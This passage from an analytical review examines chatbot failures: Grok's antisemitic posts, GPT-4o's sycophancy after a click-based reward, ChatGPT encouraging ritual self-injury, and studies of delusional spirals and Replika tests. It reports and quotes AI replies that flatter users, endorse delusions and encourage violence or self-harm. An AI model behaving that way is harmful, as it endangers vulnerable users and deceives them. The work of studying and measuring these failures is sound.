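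Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, is more cautious about the training text. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he accepts that posts on X may have become more hateful as the company relaxed its moderation, and that xAI's pretraining data may have shifted as a result. But he says it is hard to know without seeing the data. A gradual shift also wouldn't explain why Grok changed so much after one update.

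Training also mattered because it should have made Grok refuse. xAI indirectly conceded this when it said that the bot stuck to the earlier posts in a thread "as opposed to responding responsibly or refusing". This is a case of competing objectives, in which the instruction about tone outweighed whatever safety training Grok had. Messing said he would try to prevent hateful output in post-training, or at least run a program that detects it, and that relying on a single system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". xAI did not announce until 8 July that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it, so any filter it had before then was too weak.

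Several people doubted that a prompt could be the main cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into racism and Nazism. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done nothing comparable. Messing thought a change in training was more likely. All three were judging the published line, before xAI named the other lines, and none of them reported a test. The other lines, about tone and engagement, are more likely to produce this failure in a thread full of extremist posts, so the objection is weaker against xAI's later account.

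Their general point is sound, though. In the ManagerBench experiments, the same added line multiplied the odds of a harmful choice by about 180 in one model and about 2 in another. Even if the three lines multiplied the odds of a hateful reply by the same amount in every model, say 100 (an invented figure), the results would differ. A model that would otherwise write one such reply in 1,000 would write about 910 in 10,000, while a model that would otherwise write one in a million would write about one in 10,000. Riedl told CNN that added words often have very little effect but sometimes push a model "over a tipping point". How close a model is to that point depends on its training.

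Mowshowitz presumed that xAI had fine-tuned Grok towards a political outlook, and he raised the possibility of emergent misalignment. In June, Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and the suggestions included Holocaust denial. Whether xAI had used any of them by July is unknown. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the company has not documented its training data or alignment methods in a form outsiders could check. The fine-tuning explanation is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it.

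xAI's repairs give a few more clues. According to The Decoder, the revised prompts still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, now with the condition that they rest on empirical evidence. The company evidently didn't think this line had caused the outbreak. By 15 July it had found two new faults in Grok 4, which Willison (2025), in *xAI*, describes. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked what it thought, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI edited the prompt to stop both, but for the second it also said that a "fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In that case, at least, the company regarded the prompt as a temporary patch on a problem in the model.

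xAI could test its claim directly by running the same threads through the July version of Grok and a model with different safety training, each with and without the three lines. If the lines did as much damage in both models, the training would matter little. xAI has the July model and the full prompt, but it hasn't published such a test. Members of Congress asked the company in their letter what it does to limit antisemitic material in its training data, and whether tests before the release had shown any warning signs.

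### GPT-4o's flattery

In the GPT-4o case, people first suspected an even milder instruction. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that it praised them extravagantly. Willison quotes a reply that called a joke business selling excrement "genius". Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* excerpts a press report in which a user easily got the model to validate a claim to be a prophet. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

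OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started to restore the previous model on Monday 28 April. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Willison (2025) published the old and new prompts on 29 April in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, using copies that someone had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one contained instructions to engage warmly yet honestly and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

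OpenAI said that the phrase about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. An affirming instruction had seemed clearly to blame, and an employee's statement supported that explanation. Willison still believed it on 30 April because there had been no denial, but he later added a correction with both points.

A line can't by itself explain trouble that began when it was already in the prompt. It could still have contributed, if the new model responded to it more strongly than the old one had. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described prompt writing as drawing up tests and then finding a prompt that passes them. A prompt chosen that way suits the model it was tested with, and may have a different effect after the model changes. To find out whether the line contributed, OpenAI would have to run the old and new models with and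 without it. It hasn't published such a comparison, so its denial is firm evidence about what changed but weaker evidence that the line had no effect.

The success of the Sunday edit doesn't show what caused the sycophancy either. The edit removed the old line but also added an explicit instruction against flattery, which would probably help whatever the cause. In the controlled tests of prompts that put accuracy first, such an instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight models, even though no faulty line had caused it.

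OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes in the same update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic, with a new reward based on users' clicks helping to weaken the main reward signal.

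The reward formula in the theory section shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply has a 10 per cent chance and that each of three changes has the same effect as raising its reward by 0.5β. One change multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.6, and raises the chance to 15.5 per cent, an increase testers might overlook or even like. All three multiply the odds by about 4.5 and raise the chance to 33 per cent. Memory and fresh data don't act only through the reward, but the effects of small changes of this kind multiply, while a tester might expect them to add.

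In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes about post-training, stresses that OpenAI had changed the model's parameters as well as the system prompt. He infers that, to turn user clicks into a reward, the company trained a separate program to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. People click thumbs down out of frustration, but it is less obvious who clicks thumbs up, and a model trained to earn those clicks may learn to solicit them. He also quotes John Schulman, a specialist in this kind of training, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as happens with clicks in ChatGPT. Lambert was working from OpenAI's published account, so his analysis explains how the reward could have caused the problem but adds no evidence that it did.

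OpenAI's tests failed to stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and user trial results. Counting thumbs-up clicks is a poor way to check a model whose training has just rewarded them, because the trial misses the same problems as the training.

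The rollback was a crude ablation that removed every training change in the update at once. OpenAI reports that the restored model was more balanced, which, together with the timing, is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery. This doesn't show that the reward from clicks was responsible, because the rollback also removed memory and the other changes. OpenAI could have trained versions of the model that each left out one change, but it reports no such results and hedges throughout its account with "we believe" and "may have played a part".

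Goedecke compares the GPT-4o and Grok cases and calls both failures "of degree, not of kind". OpenAI wanted users to feel good and Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, but both models went further than intended. The comparison is persuasive about the aims. It may also help to explain why OpenAI's testing missed the problem, since each step towards the intended personality looked like an improvement until the model had gone too far. However, the two companies gave nearly opposite explanations. xAI said the fault lay in Grok's instructions rather than the model, while OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's behaviour to training and ruled out the instruction as the cause.

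### ChatGPT and the ritual conversations

The ritual conversations began with a reader's tip to The Atlantic. He had been watching a programme that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT for background. The answers alarmed him. Lila Shroff, who wrote the article, and two colleagues then had similar conversations in separate chats, on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1149* (2025) dates the incident to 22 July 2025, two days before the article appeared.

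The journalists opened with harmless questions, such as a request to learn more about Molech. The chatbot moved on to ceremonies that involved self-injury, and in one conversation it suggested that killing another person could sometimes be honourable. When one journalist admitted being nervous about an offering, it praised the nervousness as a sign of taking the practice seriously. It also kept proposing the next step, inviting the user to type a set phrase to receive a longer ritual, so the user only had to accept.

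The Atlantic provides good evidence that this happened. Three people reproduced the behaviour repeatedly, which is much stronger evidence than a single screenshot. But the article doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, and the incident database lists no other report. OpenAI saw portions of the conversations and declined an interview.

Shroff's direct request for self-harm instructions serves as an informal control. The product refused that request and brought up a crisis hotline, but it complied in another setting with the same learned material and presumably the same system prompt. The difference must therefore lie in the conversation, which would fit mismatched generalisation.

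The ritual requests differed from the direct one in at least two ways, though. They used the language of worship, and they came after many friendly turns. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can degrade in long conversations, so length alone might have been enough. To separate the two effects, someone could make the ritual request in the first message of a new chat and the direct request at the end of a long conversation about something harmless.

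It is also unclear whether the model recognised the danger. Some of its advice came with safety warnings, and it offered a breathing exercise to calm a nervous user. It may have recognised the harm and gone ahead anyway, or it may have been imitating advice about risky practices, which often includes such warnings. OpenAI has not published measurements of the model's activations in these conversations, which might settle the question.

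Shroff offers two explanations of her own. She writes that ChatGPT "likely went rogue" because its training covered much of the text online, "presumably including material about demonic self-mutilation". The inference is reasonable, but she had no access to the training data, and a model could produce these replies without training on documents of that exact kind. It could combine material from histories of ancient religion, horror fiction and occult handbooks with an encouraging tone learned from self-help writing or in post-training.

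She also suggests that the program's top priority seems to be keeping people talking by cheering them on. That behaviour could come from an instruction to affirm users, a reward based on users' approval, or a persona that the conversation brought out. The article doesn't include the system prompt that ChatGPT used in July, and nobody has published a test that changed the prompt while keeping the conversation the same. OpenAI could easily run one by replaying the journalists' messages with and without each line of the prompt about tone or engagement, and counting the replies that encouraged injury.

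The table compares what is known about the three cases.

| Case | Instruction | Learned material | Gap in safety training | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI blames three lines, including ones about tone and engagement; outsiders first blamed a published line about political incorrectness | Antisemitic tropes from training, with some material supplied by posts on X; specific sources unknown | Refusals gave way in hostile threads, and no filter stopped the posts | Moderate for the prompt, as the timing fits but the ablations are xAI's own and unpublished; weak for any particular training data |
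| GPT-4o, April 2025 | "Match the user's vibe" was the first suspect; OpenAI says it wasn't the cause | A habit of agreeing, probably strengthened by user ratings; no link to particular pretraining text | A new reward weakened the main signal, and no launch test covered sycophancy | Strong that the update caused it; moderate for the reward, as OpenAI published no test of each change |
| ChatGPT rituals, July 2025 | Unknown; no published test of the system prompt | Text about the occult and self-injury, inferred by the reporter | A blunt request led to a hotline, but ceremonial requests got encouragement | Strong that it happened repeatedly; weak for any particular cause |

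## Studies of conversations with deployed chatbots

The Atlantic's journalists showed that ChatGPT could encourage a ritual injury, but not how often ordinary users receive such replies. To estimate that rate, researchers need many conversations with real products, either donated by users or staged by the researchers. These conversations can also help them distinguish harmful content that agrees with something a user believes or plans from harmful content that answers a request the model should have refused. Refusal training mainly addresses the second kind.

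### Chat logs from 19 users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who, by their own or a relative's account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Some logs came through a survey the researchers ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with such experiences. Where the logs included the model's name, it was usually GPT-4o.

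After reading the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied, and set a cutoff of 7 or 9 depending on the code. They labelled 560 items themselves to compare. Gemini's labels matched the majority label on 77.9 per cent of these items. Of its 124 errors, 116 were false alarms and 8 were misses.

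On average across participants, the chatbot praised or encouraged the user in 65 per cent of its messages and endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent. It encouraged or enabled physical harm far less often. The last column of the table below multiplies each count by the share of Gemini's positive labels that people confirmed.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Messages flagged | Confirmed in the check | Rough corrected count |
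| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed a delusion | 59,822 | 9 of 12 | 44,900 |
| Encouraged or enabled violence | 179 | 3 of 10 | 54 |
| Encouraged or enabled self-harm | 106 | 3 of 10 | 32 |

By this estimate, the chatbots endorsed a delusion about 500 times for each message that promoted physical harm. The ratio is very rough because it rests on a few dozen checked messages. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample was bound to contain a lot of agreement with delusions, and the ratio doesn't describe chatbots in general.

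None of the codes records whether the user asked for the harmful content. The two codes for physical harm cover both practical instructions and encouragement, but the codebook gives examples only of encouragement. The logs therefore can't be used to calculate how often the chatbot answered requests it should have refused, though the number of such answers about self-harm and violence must have been small.

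A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion can end up encouraging violence, even when the user hasn't asked for help. In one exchange, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot accepted his belief and suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

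Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. They then looked at the three messages that followed each one. After suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent. The paper gives two rates for encouraging violence, 33.3 per cent in a figure and 17 per cent in the text. Either could be far too high, since people checked 10 of the labels for encouraging violence and confirmed only 3. Only two participants expressed violent thoughts in five or more messages, so the rate mostly describes very few people's conversations.

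### Longer conversations

Certain messages tended to come before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, the researchers fitted

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (behaviour present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation)

so that e^β₁ compares the length of what followed a message with and without the behaviour. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side, and more than 1.5 times as long after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

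These messages may have kept people talking, but the formula does not account for differences between participants, and one person sent 31 per cent of all messages. Someone who tends to have long, romantic conversations would produce the same pattern even if no single message prolonged them. In Johnson and Huo's regression, apparently on the same people's logs, conversation length alone made no detectable difference to whether a reply was harmful.

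A replay provides better evidence, because researchers can keep the user's message the same and change how much conversation comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and excerpts from 18 of the logs. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies, and in 41.1 per cent with 350 earlier messages added. The longer tests could use only conversations that had enough earlier messages, so the two figures don't come from identical sets.

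Every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, even after the researchers controlled for the share of previous replies that showed the same behaviour. This suggests that earlier messages affect these two behaviours by more than just adding examples of bad replies. Sycophancy and the encouragement of harm didn't clearly change.

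### The same conversations with newer models

In their main test, Moore and colleagues replayed 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages to a range of models. They chose excerpts in which the original chatbot clearly showed the behaviour being studied. At each user turn, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored the reply but didn't add it to the conversation, so every model received the same messages.

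The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. Each column is based on different excerpts, so models can be compared fairly only within a column.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Encouraged or enabled violence | Encouraged or enabled self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
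| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 28.0 |

Across all models and settings, the models endorsed delusions at rates from 0.2 per cent, for GPT-5.4 with more reasoning and for its smaller Mini version, to 62.3 per cent, for Grok 4.20. The conversations were the same, so the differences must come from the models or their settings. The test did not include newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. Qwen3.5 9B endorsed few delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model can avoid agreeing with a user and still fail to help them.

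Refusing more often doesn't explain why some models did better. A separate classifier labelled only 5.4 per cent of all replies as refusals, and the rate differed little between models. GPT-5.4 must have avoided most delusions by answering differently, which a test of refusals would not measure.

The researchers could read the larger Qwen3.5 model's written reasoning, which often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story. It then told the user that it had been born to travel the world with her. Her messages gave little sign that she was role-playing.

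### Simulated users on Replika

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a finished product, the app Replika, which offers an AI friend or romantic partner.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash play nine people at high risk, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders. One was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions of these users. After some introductory conversation with Replika, each simulated user went through nine scenarios of about 15 turns, and GPT-5 labelled Replika's 1,674 replies.

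The overall share of harmful replies is 15.2 per cent in the paper's text, but 14.2 per cent when calculated from its counts by type of user. The last two columns below cover the four scenarios written for each type of user.

| Simulated user | Harmful replies overall | Highest rate in a scenario | Lowest rate in a scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Making up for eating, and fear of judgement: 62.5% each | Secrecy: 43.8% |
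| PTSD | 14.5% | Substance use: 56.2% | Dissociation: 0% |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people: 46.9% | Active suicidal thoughts: 0% |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy: 31.2% | Blame: 0% |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | 0% in all four | 0% in all four |

All the users also went through five shared scenarios. Risky sexual role-play had the highest rate, at 48.6 per cent. Most single-scenario rates are based on only about 30 replies, so small differences between them mean little.

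The results for depression suggest Replika's safeguards worked best when the danger was explicit. None of its replies to active suicidal thoughts counted as harmful, but nearly half of its replies to a user withdrawing from other people did. In one, it told the user they didn't need anyone else. When a user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, Replika praised them for taking responsibility and promised to support them.

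By the paper's counts, 235 of the 237 harmful replies supported the user or mirrored what they had said. Such replies made up 91 per cent of all replies, so most of the harm would have fallen in this group even if the type of reply made no difference. But they were also harmful more often, at a rate of 15.4 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the other replies, which were neutral, changed the subject or set a limit.

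GPT-5 assigned both labels, and it may have been more likely to label a reply harmful if it had already labelled it supportive. Its harm labels matched people's on 86.8 per cent of 250 examples, but if harm was as rare in those examples as in the full set, a program that always answered "harmless" would have matched them about as often.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, another companion app, and classed 35.7 per cent of its replies as harmful. Again, most of these came after supportive or mirroring replies to risky statements. The rates for both apps come from staged conversations and do not measure what patients experience. The simulated users had instructions to stay on a dangerous subject, whereas a real person might change the subject, stop replying or phone a friend.

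### The unseen system prompt

Replika's tendency to support whatever the user says could come from a system prompt that tells it to be affirming, from its training, or from the romantic setting the researchers chose. The researchers used the app through an automated web browser and couldn't see its system prompt. They also didn't send the same messages to the underlying model outside the app, so their results measure the product as a whole.

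ChatGPT's export files can contain messages hidden from the user, typically from the system or its tools. Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis, though they note that such messages can influence the replies people see. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover everything the chatbot received.

In DelusionEval, researchers replayed excerpts from chatbot conversations to GPT-4o. It endorsed a delusion in 36.7 per cent of its new replies, compared with 85.4 per cent of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of earlier chats or a different version of the model could have caused part of the gap. But the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were especially bad, so a second attempt would usually look better anyway. Replaying randomly chosen excerpts would remove this effect and give a fairer estimate of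 how much the product contributed.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used known prompts, supplied by the researchers, but tested ten models rather than finished products. Each model played a companion described in a short character card, while a simulated user tried to elicit a particular failure. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent with one turn to 28.1 per cent with seven. No model was tested without a character, so the study could not isolate the card's effect.

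### What a product would have to disclose

Chat logs and tests of finished products show only the combined effect of the system prompt and the training. To separate the two, a researcher needs to run the same conversations with all or part of the prompt removed, and also with differently trained models under the same prompt.

For the first comparison, the company would have to disclose the exact text the model received before each reply, including anything added from memory, along with the model's version and any action by a filter. A published prompt isn't enough, since the prompts xAI had published lacked the lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Researchers would also need to run the same version of the model with a changed prompt, even after the company had withdrawn that version from the product.

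Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers and health authorities. These records would provide far more cases than 19 volunteers can, but they wouldn't show how common such conversations are. To measure that, a company would also have to share a random sample of ordinary conversations, with protections for the people in them.

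Comparisons of training are harder to arrange. A company could let researchers test versions of the model saved before and after each change in post-training, which would show whether a new reward or set of examples had made the model more agreeable. Access to the pretraining text would help researchers find possible sources of a harmful reply, but to confirm a source they would still have to train models with and without that text.
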